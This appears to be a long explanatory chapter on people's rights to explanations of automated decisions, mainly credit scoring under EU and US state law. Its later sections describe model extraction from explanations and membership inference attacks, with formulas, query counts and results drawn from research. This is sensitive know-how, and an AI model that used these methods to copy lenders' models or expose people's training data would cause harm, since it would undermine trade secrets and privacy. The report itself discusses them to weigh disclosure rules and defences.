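European law therefore requires more detail than American law, which requires only a named factor. If Dana Reed had applied to a bank in Vienna, its letter might have told her that she would have been approved with three recent inquiries, and her data would have shown that the bank counted seven. She could then have checked whether the count was wrong and whether correcting it would have been enough to get her approved. Langenbucher also thinks that counterfactual explanations could suit the ruling, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*.

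But the judges did not say which change a company must describe, or how many. A lender like Paul Novak's could still pick the change that drew the least attention to its weak data. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how a company used their data as well as which data it used. That would rule out some explanations that give little detail, but the press release is not binding, and the matching sentence in the judgment mentions only which data the company used.

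The words "actually applied" forbid an invented reason like those Citibank's employees used, but they don't give the person a way to detect one. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must be detailed enough for CK to verify it, and the CJEU replied that she could check her data through the right of access. The CJEU didn't give her an automatic right to the formula or the list of other scores, but it did require the agency, if it had really rated her a bad risk, to explain why that result differed from the good score it showed her. Someone given a false explanation that fits the refusal would have no such contradiction to point to.

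### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow national lawmakers to decide the outcome in advance in this way. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and can order full or partial disclosure. The person should still receive some information. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal personal data about others, as the expert's list of scores might.

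*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, notes that consumers still have no direct right to the weights in a credit score, but calls the ruling a first step. The ruling may matter more than that suggests, because a regulator that has the formula can test whether the company's explanation is true, which CK could hardly do even if she had the formula. The arrangement in the Idaho benefits case was similar, except that in Europe the person may never see the scoring records.

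How often regulators will see a formula depends partly on how companies respond. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) finds it "concerning" that companies may have to give secrets to an authority. It suggests they reduce this risk by preparing simple explanations of the process and the data, so they don't have to disclose technical information. This would make letters more readable, but more of them would go unchecked, because nobody compares a letter with the formula unless someone disputes it.

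The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the CJEU's ruling. The contract would have cost her about €640 over that time. After the ruling she still did not have her explanation, because the CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR right applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Dun & Bradstreet could have objected that it had not made the decision, since the phone operator refused the contract. The operator may not have known how the score worked. American applicants face the same split between lender and credit bureau.

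In a December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. The agency then owes the explanation, even though the other company sent the refusal.

The test leaves a gap for applicants whose lenders use scores less mechanically. Suppose one bank refuses everyone with a score below 300, while another considers the score alongside pay slips and an interview. The first bank draws strongly on the score, and the second arguably doesn't. An applicant with the same score at both banks could therefore demand an explanation from the agency if she applied to the first, but perhaps not if she applied to the second. Whether she could demand one would depend on the bank's internal practices, which she cannot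 see.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

A newer law covers most such borrowers. Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, gives consumers rights whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, notes that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's. A third rule, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems.

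| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, which the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who explains | The company responsible for the automated decision | The lender | The organization that used the system |
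| What it must explain | The logic involved, its significance and the expected consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| What the person can do next | Ask for a human to intervene, respond, and contest the decision | Respond, and request a review of the assessment and the decision | The article adds no right to contest |

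The right to a review may help borrowers more than the explanation. In the United States, Reed would have to apply again after getting a false inquiry removed, while a European borrower can ask the lender to review the same decision using the correct figure.

The directive also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. When Amoco counted Cherry's ZIP code against her, objecting that it was irrelevant was not enough. Under the directive, a European borrower refused because of her neighborhood could argue that her neighbors' debts are not among her own financial circumstances. To make that argument, she needs only an explanation that honestly names the factor.

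The directive is less clear about how much detail a lender must give. Górski lists readings of "logic" that range from a bare statement that the bank used AI to a set of formulas describing how the model turned the borrower's data into a result. He considers the GDPR an important guide because the two laws use similar words. A court that agreed would probably apply the CJEU's standard and reject both extremes, the bare statement as uninformative and the formulas as unintelligible.

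Article 86 asks for "clear and meaningful explanations", but its wording requires only a fairly low level of detail on the scale, because the "main elements of the decision" could be a list of factors. It also requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, which none of the levels includes. This could be whether a recruiter read every application or only the 20 that the software ranked highest. A rejected candidate needs to know this to argue that nobody considered her experience. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay on these laws, lists recruitment, workplace decisions, credit, and life and health insurance among the uses covered.

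Legal writers disagree about how much Article 86 adds, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, since the Consumer Credit Directive covers that. *Right to explanation*, an analysis on a blog about AI law, also argues that the GDPR leaves it limited scope, whereas *Déjà vu?*, an academic comparison of the two laws, finds that it offers complementary protection. These positions are easy to reconcile, because Article 86 adds little for a borrower but may add more for a job applicant. If a manager rejects her after looking at an AI ranking, the GDPR may not cover the decision because a person made it, and no equivalent of the credit directive protects her. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization, calls the right essential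 for accountability and redress.

It is unclear whether people can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act yet. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, gave August 2, 2026 as the starting date. An amendment to the Act came into force a week earlier. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is not in the chapter with those duties, which suggests that the right began on time. But the right depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the chapter applies.

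The GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 22, may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that companies could more easily justify automating decisions about contracts. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes Article 22 as current law in October 2026 and connects it to an €825 million fine on Uber.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), it will require banks to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers. Banks will also have to show customers all the data that the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies.

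Colorado's list gives level 2 detail for every factor, which fills a gap in federal law. Reed's federal notice lists the number of recent inquiries as a factor without giving the number, while Colorado's list would show that the bank counted seven. It would also show the occupation the bank recorded for her, which she couldn't find in any credit report. Colorado's law also helps people who are refused a checking account. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives them no right to reasons because it covers only credit.

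A complete list is also useful because it would have to include factors that a short list of reasons can leave out, such as the college default rates that Earnest allegedly omitted. People can see what is missing from it as well. Terry Fischl, for example, could have noticed that his mortgage was absent without knowing anything about how the lender judged him.

The disadvantage is that some credit models have hundreds of inputs, and a customer who receives hundreds of figures may not know which to check first. A bank could reduce this problem by marking the figures behind the four federal reasons and listing them first. Customers in Colorado would still not learn how much a corrected figure would have changed the result, which is what the CJEU suggested telling CK.

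California's approach is closer to Europe's. In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters, including loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. For businesses already using such technology, the duties begin on January 1, 2027. On request, a business must explain the outcome and the logic it applied to the person's data. People can separately ask it to correct inaccurate personal information.

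California's exemptions are wide, however. A business may leave trade secrets out of its explanation without first submitting them to a regulator, a step the CJEU requires. The state's privacy law also exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy or credit reporting law. Much of what a bank knows about a loan applicant is therefore exempt, so a Californian refused a loan will often get only the federal notice. The rules should matter more to tenants and job applicants, who have no federal right to a list of principal reasons.

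### Whether the European right works

Before 2025, European courts sometimes required little detail in explanations of automated decisions. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a survey by Ljubisa Metikos and Jef Ausloos, collected rulings from across the EU, and Górski relies on it for several national cases. In one, an Amsterdam appeals court required a company to disclose only how much each factor weighed across all cases. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Other courts refused to order disclosures detailed enough for people to recalculate their scores.

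The last group of rulings fits the CJEU's judgment, but the Amsterdam approach now looks too weak. The CJEU described a right to an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism, and a national court would have trouble accepting averages as an explanation of one person's result. If Novak learned that payment history accounts for 35% of the average score, he still wouldn't know whether his own payment history had lowered his score. These rulings all came before the judgment, so they cannot show whether national judges now require more detailed explanations.

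Górski doubts that more explanation of the usual kind would help. In his view, companies comply with the law but give people nothing they can use, only the output of tools built for engineers, such as weights and attributions. He calls this a "regulatory fiction". He compares a model's calculations to a judge's brain activity. The losing side in a court case expects a judgment that sets out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not a record of the judge's neurons. Górski thinks someone refused a loan should get the same kind of justification.

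His strongest point is that a borrower often needs to know why a factor is relevant, which none of the levels includes. European data protection guidelines already recommend something similar, asking companies to say which categories of data they used and why they consider them relevant. American lenders have no comparable duty. If Amoco had owed Cherry such an explanation, it would have had to defend using her neighbors' payment records.

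The evidence for the "fiction" is thinner. The studies Górski describes mostly tested lawyers, who struggled with text highlighted by software and with technical explanations of tax decisions. Refused borrowers reading a sentence about their income are in a different position. One of his own examples also weakens his claim. From a counterfactual explanation, an applicant could learn that the bank would have approved her if she were 50 or younger. That explanation is technical but easy to understand, and she could use it as evidence of age discrimination.

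A justification is also weaker than a technical explanation in one way, because it is meant to persuade, and a bank can argue persuasively for a refusal without knowing why its model refused. Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate, but language models sometimes invent drawbacks even when given true attributions. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" is a sensible limit, so a bank should justify the factors its model used and no others.

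*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) works out what several areas of European law require of explanation methods. It concludes that existing methods do not fully meet those requirements, especially on whether an explanation is correct and how confident anyone can be in it. This objection applies mainly to complex models, because a simple scorecard needs no approximate explanation method. Three of the researchers, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, have since reviewed the academic work that tries to connect explainable AI with the law. SmarterArticles reports that they found most of it fails to do so. That finding concerns research and does not show that companies' letters are useless.

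Other critics think that explanations alone cannot support a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a company does not do enough to comply with the GDPR's right to contest if it offers only the output of explanation tools. They question whether a company should automate a decision at all if it can't adequately help people challenge it. Stewart (2026), an independent researcher, would let people test a system with altered facts before any lawsuit so that they can generate their own evidence. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* treats explainable AI as legally necessary but insufficient without genuine human oversight and a right to challenge the result.

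European law now provides part of what these critics want. A borrower can see her data, learn what change in it would have altered the decision, and ask for a review, which is most of what she needs to correct a wrong figure. The law helps her much less if she suspects that the explanation is false, because she then has to persuade a regulator or court to examine the model. CK's experience suggests that few people will do this over a small contract.

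Regulators can investigate without waiting for a complaint. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. Privacy Track expects the authorities to check whether human reviewers really make the decisions and whether candidates can access their data. The authorities could also find out how often explanations are true by comparing a sample of rejection letters with the records of the systems behind them.

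## Trade secrets and copying a model from its explanations

Companies that resist detailed explanations often argue, as Dun & Bradstreet did against CK, that they would reveal a trade secret. A lender may spend years collecting repayment records and developing a model from them. If a rival could rebuild the model from refusal letters, which computer scientists call model extraction, it could compete for the same good customers without that expense.

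The risk depends on the level of detail. Level 1 reveals little, because lenders already know that their rivals look at late payments, although they might not know about an unusual factor. Level 2 adds only the applicant's own data. Level 3 is riskier because it shows a point at which the model switches from refusal to approval. Levels 4 and 5 disclose part or all of the model itself.

### Two courts that protected the formula

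On January 28, 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed a woman's claim to be told how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated her score. Her car financing had at first fallen through because SCHUFA supplied incorrect information about her, according to the Baden-Württemberg data protection commissioner (2014). The court held that SCHUFA had to tell her which of her data it had used, but not how much weight it gave them or which groups it compared her with. It reasoned that the law then in force was meant to let people recognize the facts behind a score and respond to them, which they could do without the formula.

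That reasoning suits her original problem, because level 2 detail is enough for a person to spot wrong data. It doesn't help someone whose data are correct but who suspects that SCHUFA miscalculated her score or compared her with the wrong group.

The commissioner responded by calling for tighter legal limits and effective enforcement. A minority opinion in a later expert report, quoted in the trade journal bank und markt (2018), went further, arguing that consumers should always learn every factor in a score and its relative weight, while the agency could keep secret how it developed and programmed the score. This distinction is useful because a rival that knows the weights still doesn't know how to produce the next version.

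The Wisconsin Supreme Court also protected a secret formula in 2016, in a case about a prison sentence. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people will reoffend, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation.

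Loomis argued that he could not check whether his COMPAS scores were accurate, because the developer, Northpointe, kept the weights secret. Bradley (2016), in *State v. Loomis*, wrote for the court that judges could consider the scores if they did not treat them as decisive. She also reasoned that Loomis could check the questions and answers on his report. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. All seven justices agreed with the result, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

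The court required warnings for judges who use COMPAS. According to the eDiscovery Daily Blog, these include that Northpointe's secrecy has prevented disclosure of how the program weighs factors, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The warnings may make judges more cautious, but judges still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high. Loomis's expert witness had testified that courts did not even know which state's population COMPAS compared defendants with.

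Loomis also suspected that COMPAS counted his sex against him, but he could not have tested this by checking his answers. *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, criticized the secrecy and argued that intellectual property law should consider social justice directly.

The German and Wisconsin courts therefore both gave people roughly level 2 detail and let the companies keep the weights secret. Neither ruling depended on evidence that a rival could copy a formula from what one person learned. A year after *Loomis*, the federal judge in the Houston teachers' case took a stricter view and let the teachers pursue their claim that they could not check their scores.

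### How many answers reveal a simple formula

Copying is easiest when a score is linear, which means that it adds up weighted factors:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The rival has to find *d* weights and the constant *b*, so it needs *d* + 1 well-chosen applications if the lender returns a score each time. Suppose a lender uses only years in the current job and the number of late payments, so the rival needs three applications. The rival submits a baseline application and scores 150. It adds one year in the job and scores 153, so each year adds 3 points. It then adds one late payment to the baseline instead and scores 130, so each late payment lowers the score by 20 points. The rival can now calculate the constant from the baseline score and the two weights.

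If the lender discloses the weights of a linear model, one explanation is enough to copy it. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. A linear model's gradient is the list of its weights. One gradient was enough to recover a linear model in the paper that classified images of 784 pixels and had no constant. Recovering it from outputs alone would take 784 queries.

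A lender can also disclose the weights indirectly by reporting Shapley values. In a linear model, a factor's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value for that factor and the reference profile's. Anyone who knows the Shapley value and the difference can divide the first by the second to find the weight, unless the difference is zero. A notice that only names the factors does not allow this calculation.

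Ordinary scorecards are harder to copy because they assign points by band. Suppose a scorecard has five factors with six bands each, and the rival knows where the bands begin. The rival must then find 30 point values. If Dana Reed's bank sent her the points for every factor, her letter would show only five of the 30, so the rival would need at least six letters. If the bank disclosed only total scores, the rival would need 26 well-chosen applications, one as a baseline and 25 that each move one factor to a different band.

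Counterfactual explanations can reveal more than they seem to. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one exact counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear model's approval rule, depending on how the lender measures distance. In an invented example, a lender approves anyone for whom

2 × monthly income in thousands + years in job ≥ 10

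An applicant with an income of 2 and one year in the job has a total of 5. The nearest approved profile, by straight-line distance, has an income of 4 and two years in the job. The changes, 2 and 1, are in the same proportion as the weights. The new profile lies exactly on the border, so the rival can also work out that the pass mark is 10.

If the lender instead minimizes the sum of the changes, the nearest approved profile has an income of 4.5 and still one year in the job. The rival learns one point on the border, but not how much a year in the job counts. With distances of this kind, Otto and colleagues' method needs d + 1 counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues' formula uses such a distance, so its short, readable explanations also reveal less about the model.

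A lender can also protect its model by giving targets with a safety margin. In Otto and colleagues' proofs, this doubles the number of queries a rival needs, because the rival must pair each counterfactual with an ordinary query. The proofs also assume that every factor can take any value, but some factors, such as how many credit cards a person has, can only be whole numbers. Rounding the targets would make an exact copy even harder.

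### Copies of more complex models

A rival can copy a neural network by training its own model to imitate the original, though not by solving a few equations. Milli and colleagues did this with models that recognize images. For handwritten digits, their copy of one network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only the output. On a harder set of photographs, copying the same type of network took 100 queries with gradients instead of 10,000 without. For two larger networks, gradients cut the number of queries only tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, gave practically no protection.

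These numbers may not apply to credit, because a refused applicant is unlikely to receive a gradient. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, 2020) tested counterfactuals, which a lender might give as explanations. They trained neural networks on census incomes, criminal defendants' records and Taiwanese credit card records. The attacker submitted other people's records from the same source, received the decision and a counterfactual for each, and trained a copy on both. With 250 queries, the copies agreed with the originals in about 90% of cases or more.

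*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) studies a more realistic case, in which only refused applicants receive a counterfactual. Earlier attacks treated each counterfactual as an ordinary approved applicant. This misplaces the copy's border between approval and refusal, because counterfactuals lie very close to the original model's border and most approved applicants do not. Dissanayake and Dutta instead trained the copy to give each counterfactual at least about a 50% probability of approval, without penalizing higher probabilities.

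| Study | What the attacker received | Queries | How good the copy was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues, handwritten digits | Gradients | 10 | 95% accurate |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | A counterfactual for every query | 250 | About 90% to 98% agreement |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | A counterfactual for every query | 1,000 | About 93% to 98% agreement |
| Dissanayake and Dutta | A counterfactual after each refusal | 400 | 94% to 99% agreement |

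The rows can't be ranked against each other because the attackers started with different information. Agreement can also make a copy look better than it is. If a lender approves 90% of applicants, a useless copy that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time. Still, on the credit card records, a copy trained on 250 decisions with counterfactuals agreed with the original about 98% of the time, while a copy from an older attack, trained on 4,948 decisions without explanations, agreed only 89% of the time.

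The choice of counterfactual affects the risk for complex models too. On home equity loan records, Dissanayake and Dutta's copy reached 96% agreement after 200 queries when the lender gave the closest counterfactual. Agreement was still 95% with counterfactuals that included a safety margin, but only 82% with a method designed to produce realistic profiles. The realistic method might protect a lender better, but a profile far from the border would give an applicant like Paul Novak a poor idea of how little he had to change.

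Attackers need less and less data to copy a model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes MEGEX, a method that needs no real data. MEGEX takes gradients directly from the explanations instead of estimating them by querying the model repeatedly, as similar attacks do. Cryptographic proofs like ExpProof's don't prevent these attacks, because an attacker can still learn from the explanation itself.

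### One refused person and a thousand queries

Attackers in these experiments could query a model hundreds of times with any records they chose, but Novak applies once and gets one letter. Applying repeatedly would add inquiries to his credit file, and he can't invent a payment history because the bank gets it from a credit bureau. A rival that wanted 400 answers would need hundreds of people with real credit files, or false identities that could pass the bank's checks.

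A single explanation of a complex model reveals very little about it. In theory, a single explanation could reveal an entire linear model, but only if it contained every weight or an exact counterfactual of the right kind. A sentence like "With three inquiries and nothing else different, we would have approved you" doesn't reveal the model, because it mentions only one factor. The trade secret argument is therefore weak when a lender uses it to refuse one person a level 3 explanation.

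The argument is stronger when someone collects many letters. In Aïvodji and colleagues' main test, the attacker needed only a random sample of ordinary people's records, not cleverly designed queries. A loan comparison website could ask 1,000 refused customers for their letters and credit reports. Copying would be harder if the site knew nothing about the lender's usual customers. In the test on census incomes, an attacker who invented records at random reached only 84% to 86% agreement after 1,000 queries.

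In 2018, a campaign tried to pool people's information in this way. It asked Germans to send in the data overviews they had received from SCHUFA, so that it could work out how the agency scored them. According to bank und markt, SCHUFA called the project contrary to the interests of business and society, and said that publishing its formula would encourage abuse and fraud. A competitor could misuse a copy made from such data, but applicants could also benefit from it. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that people could use a model built from pooled information to estimate their chances before they apply, and so avoid a refusal that goes on their record.

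Copying a lender's decisions also does not give a rival everything it needs to compete. The lender will retrain its model, and the rival can't do the same without its own repayment records. A credit agency is even better protected because customers pay for its files as well as its formula. A rival that learned SCHUFA's formula would still lack its data on about 68 million people.

### SCHUFA publishes a score

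SCHUFA published a scoring formula eight years after it argued against disclosure. The new score started on March 17, 2026, according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from BBVA, a bank that uses it. The score replaced about 250 data points with 12 criteria, including payment defaults, recent inquiries, and the ages of a person's address, oldest bank contract and oldest credit card. SCHUFA gives points for each criterion, and anyone can add up their own points to get their score, which ranges from 100 to 999. Companies see the same score as the customer.

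This is level 4 detail, and for some criteria it lets people infer the value that SCHUFA used. For example, SCHUFA awards 99 points to someone with no more than one inquiry from outside the banking sector in the past year, and 0 points to someone with four or more. A customer who sees 0 points knows that SCHUFA counted at least four inquiries. If she remembers only one, she can dispute that count.

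The score does not explain a bank's refusal, though. SCHUFA says it can't tell customers what score will get them a contract, because each company decides for itself and often adds its own data, such as income. A customer who learns her score still doesn't know what score the bank required, and she may not know whether the bank relied on hers at all.

SCHUFA's experience also provides only limited evidence about what happens when a company publishes its secrets, because SCHUFA published a new, simpler formula rather than the one the court had protected. For its older industry-specific scores, it still discloses only the types of data used, such as past defaults and credit utilization, and not the points assigned to them. SCHUFA reported that about 25% of the companies that had bought the older scores were using the new one, including 8 of its 100 largest customers. It expected about half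 of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of 2026.

There is no clear evidence yet that publishing its formula has hurt SCHUFA's business. The trade association BIIA reported that SCHUFA postponed the launch from late 2025 until more companies had switched. Companies have to change their own systems to switch, and banks generally need their regulator's approval, so slow switching doesn't show that they dislike a public formula. BIIA also reported that SCHUFA's revenue grew in 2025, but that was before the launch. A fair test would compare companies that switched with those that didn't on how many of their customers' debts went unpaid and whether they stayed with SCHUFA.

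Critics have mostly complained about how the score treats people. The consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyzed cases that German advice centers collected between March and May. One man with no debts and more than €300,000 in available funds objected to his score of 695. Another person lost points for switching to cheaper providers. Someone else asked, "What does my apartment have to do with my finances?" The cases are unusually striking, so they do not show how common such problems are.

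These complaints show that people can use a published formula. They had to know that the age of an address counted before they could object to the points for it. One customer wanted to correct that entry, but SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA penalized him for being young. According to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that age is not one of its criteria, but a 22-year-old can't have held a credit card for 15 years. He now knows which criteria to challenge, though he would need other people's scores to prove that they put young people at a disadvantage without improving the predictions.

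Some customers still found their scores incomprehensible and reported that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general remarks. Many wanted to know why a criterion mattered, or why they had lost a good rating when nothing in their lives had changed, which the published points don't show. vzbv hoped for more from a new section of German data protection law that sets rules for scoring from November 2026.

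### Limited disclosure

A company can let someone check its formula without publishing it. Several arrangements are meant to give the applicant a reliable answer without revealing the model to rivals.

| Arrangement | How it protects the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A judge or regulator inspects the formula in private | Neither the applicant nor a rival sees it | The judge may be unable to test it, and the applicant can't point out mistakes |
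| An expert bound to secrecy recomputes the result | Only the expert sees the formula | Cost, and the expert may also need other people's data |
| The company limits how often anyone can query the model | No one person can collect enough answers | Several people can pool their answers |
| The company publishes the weights but not how it developed them | Rivals do not learn how to build the next version | Rivals can use the current version |

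The CJEU's ruling in CK already provides for private inspection in Europe. In an American credit lawsuit, a judge can order the parties to keep a lender's standards confidential after they are disclosed in discovery, much as the Idaho court suggested for the Medicaid scoring booklet.

An expert is usually more useful than a judge working alone. A judge who reads a list of weights learns little about whether the bank applied them correctly to Novak. An expert could enter his data, remove the stranger's late payment, and report that his total should be 205, not 165. Novak would then have what he needs to contest the refusal, and the bank would have revealed almost nothing about its scorecard. But the expert needs enough access to do this, and the Houston teachers' expert could not reproduce their scores.

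Few people can afford an expert to settle a dispute over a small loan or a €10 phone contract. A regulator could spread the cost, since many customers have scores from the same formula. A $5,000 review would be far too expensive for one refused customer, but it would come to $5 each for 1,000. The expert could also check for mistakes that no individual would notice, such as points the bank had entered in the wrong row.

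Limits on queries matter most if lenders offer the tool that Freiesleben and colleagues propose, which lets refused applicants try out different figures. Aïvodji and colleagues warn that a company will struggle to recognize an attack that needs few queries, because the queries look like ordinary customers' requests, and that an attacker can spread them over several accounts. A company can also hide a watermark in its model, a pattern that would reappear in a copy. But it can look for the pattern only if the thief lets outsiders query the copy, and a rival lender would probably keep the copy private.

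The tool's design can reduce the risk of copying more than a limit on tries alone. Suppose each applicant gets ten tries. If the tool returned exact scores, two people could pool their answers to recover a linear formula with 15 factors, which takes 16 answers. The tool should therefore answer only "approved" or "refused" and let applicants change only the entries they dispute. Reed could still find out whether five inquiries instead of seven would have got her the card, but a rival would need many more people to learn the bank's formula.

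## Explanations that reveal other people's data

Lenders build their models from past customers' records, so an explanation of one person's refusal can reveal something about someone else. The clearest example is a comparison with a real applicant. Suppose Dana Reed's bank describes the most similar person it approved as a 41-year-old dental assistant in Reed's ZIP code with two recent inquiries, $2,150 in card debt and an old bankruptcy. If Reed works at a dental clinic, she may know who that is. An average, such as "approved applicants like you had 2.3 inquiries", is much safer because it doesn't describe any one person.

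Averages can still reveal one person's data if the group changes. If a bank reports that its 50 comparison applicants earn $60,000 on average, then adds one person and reports an average of $60,400, anyone who sees both reports can calculate that the new person earns $80,400. A bank avoids this by calculating its averages once, when it develops the scorecard.

A notice can also expose the comparison applicant's data without describing her. If Paul Novak learns that he earned 20 points for card balances, 18 fewer than one real applicant, he can work out that she earned 38. Anyone with the scorecard can then look up which balances earn 38 points.

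Some programs that search for counterfactual explanations return real records from the training data. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, counted how often this happened. One method discloses a whole record by design, because it returns the closest training record with the desired result. Another, NICE, copies values from that closest record into the applicant's until the decision changes. On census records with nine factors, each NICE counterfactual exactly matched an average of 0.76 training records. On home equity credit records with 23 factors, it almost never matched one. Wachter and colleagues' formula, which adjusts the applicant's own figures, produced no exact matches on either dataset.

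*What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a refused applicant to retrieve the nearest accepted record without showing the institution her own. This protects her data but can still expose someone else's, because the record she retrieves may belong to another person.

### How membership inference works

An explanation that contains no real record can still help an attacker work out whether a lender used a given person's record to train its model. This is called membership inference. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was used. That fact may be sensitive if, for example, the lender trained the model on people in a debt relief program. It reveals much less if the training data cover most adults in the country.

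The attack works because training tends to push the border between approval and refusal away from the records in the training data. A refused person whose record the lender used in training may therefore be further from approval than a similar person whose record it did not use, and a counterfactual shows roughly how far she is.

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, turn this into an attack that needs only one counterfactual for each target:

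1. The attacker obtains the target's record, *x*, and the lender's counterfactual for it, *x′*, and measures the distance between them, c(x, x′).
2. Using similar people's records but not the target's, the attacker trains several "shadow models" that imitate the lender's.
3. The attacker generates a counterfactual for *x* from each shadow model. Their distances show what is normal for someone outside the training data.
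4. If the lender's distance is unusually long, the attacker concludes that the lender trained its model on the target's record.

The attacker calculates the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of the logarithms of the shadow distances, and flags the target as a member of the training data if:

ln c(x, x′) > μ + zσ

The value of *z* sets the false alarm rate, and a *z* of 2.33 gives a rate of 1%. If μ is 0.7 and σ is 0.3, an outsider's typical distance is about 2, and the attacker flags anyone whose distance is above about 4.

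### How many people the distance attack finds

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained neural networks on 5,000 records from each of three datasets and gave the attacker another 5,000 for the shadow models. The table shows the share of members the attack found when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members; random guessing would find 1% of members.

| Data | Wachter and colleagues' formula | Random search | Generative model |
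|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 1.35% | 3.72% | 5.13% |
| Census incomes | 1.58% | 0.95% | 1.34% |
| Diabetes patients | 1.13% | 1.59% | No counterfactuals found |

The attack was therefore close to guessing on two of the three datasets. At the best result, 5.13%, an attacker who tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, so 84% of the people flagged would be members. Members usually make up less than half of the people tested. If only one in 20 is a member, the attack would flag about 190 non-members for every 51 members, and 21% of the people flagged would be members.

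The 5.13% also depends on reversing the rule, so that the attacker flags people whose counterfactuals are close to them instead of far away. The reversal was needed because the generative model, which learns to produce realistic profiles, apparently placed its counterfactuals closer to members than to non-members. An attacker who didn't know this would have flagged the wrong people.

Babaei and colleagues repeated the distance attack on home equity records with four kinds of counterfactual. The attack identified between 0.4% and 1.5% of members at the same rate of false alarms, and overall it did no better than guessing. In both studies, the risk was small for Wachter and colleagues' formula. Babaei and colleagues did not test the generative method that had leaked most, so that larger result remains unconfirmed.

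In simulations, the attack worked better when records had more factors. Larger models made the attack much stronger when records had 150 factors, but not when they had 50. A scorecard with 15 factors is therefore a poor target, and a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs may be a better one.

### Attributions and cited examples

Feature attributions can also reveal whether someone's data was used to train a model. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) examines gradients, which measure how sensitive the model is to each factor. Gradients are large near the model's decision boundary and vary widely from factor to factor. People whose attributions vary little are probably far from the boundary, where training data tends to lie, so the attacker guesses that their data was used in training. The table shows each model's accuracy on its training data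 and on new data, alongside the result of the attack.

| Data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
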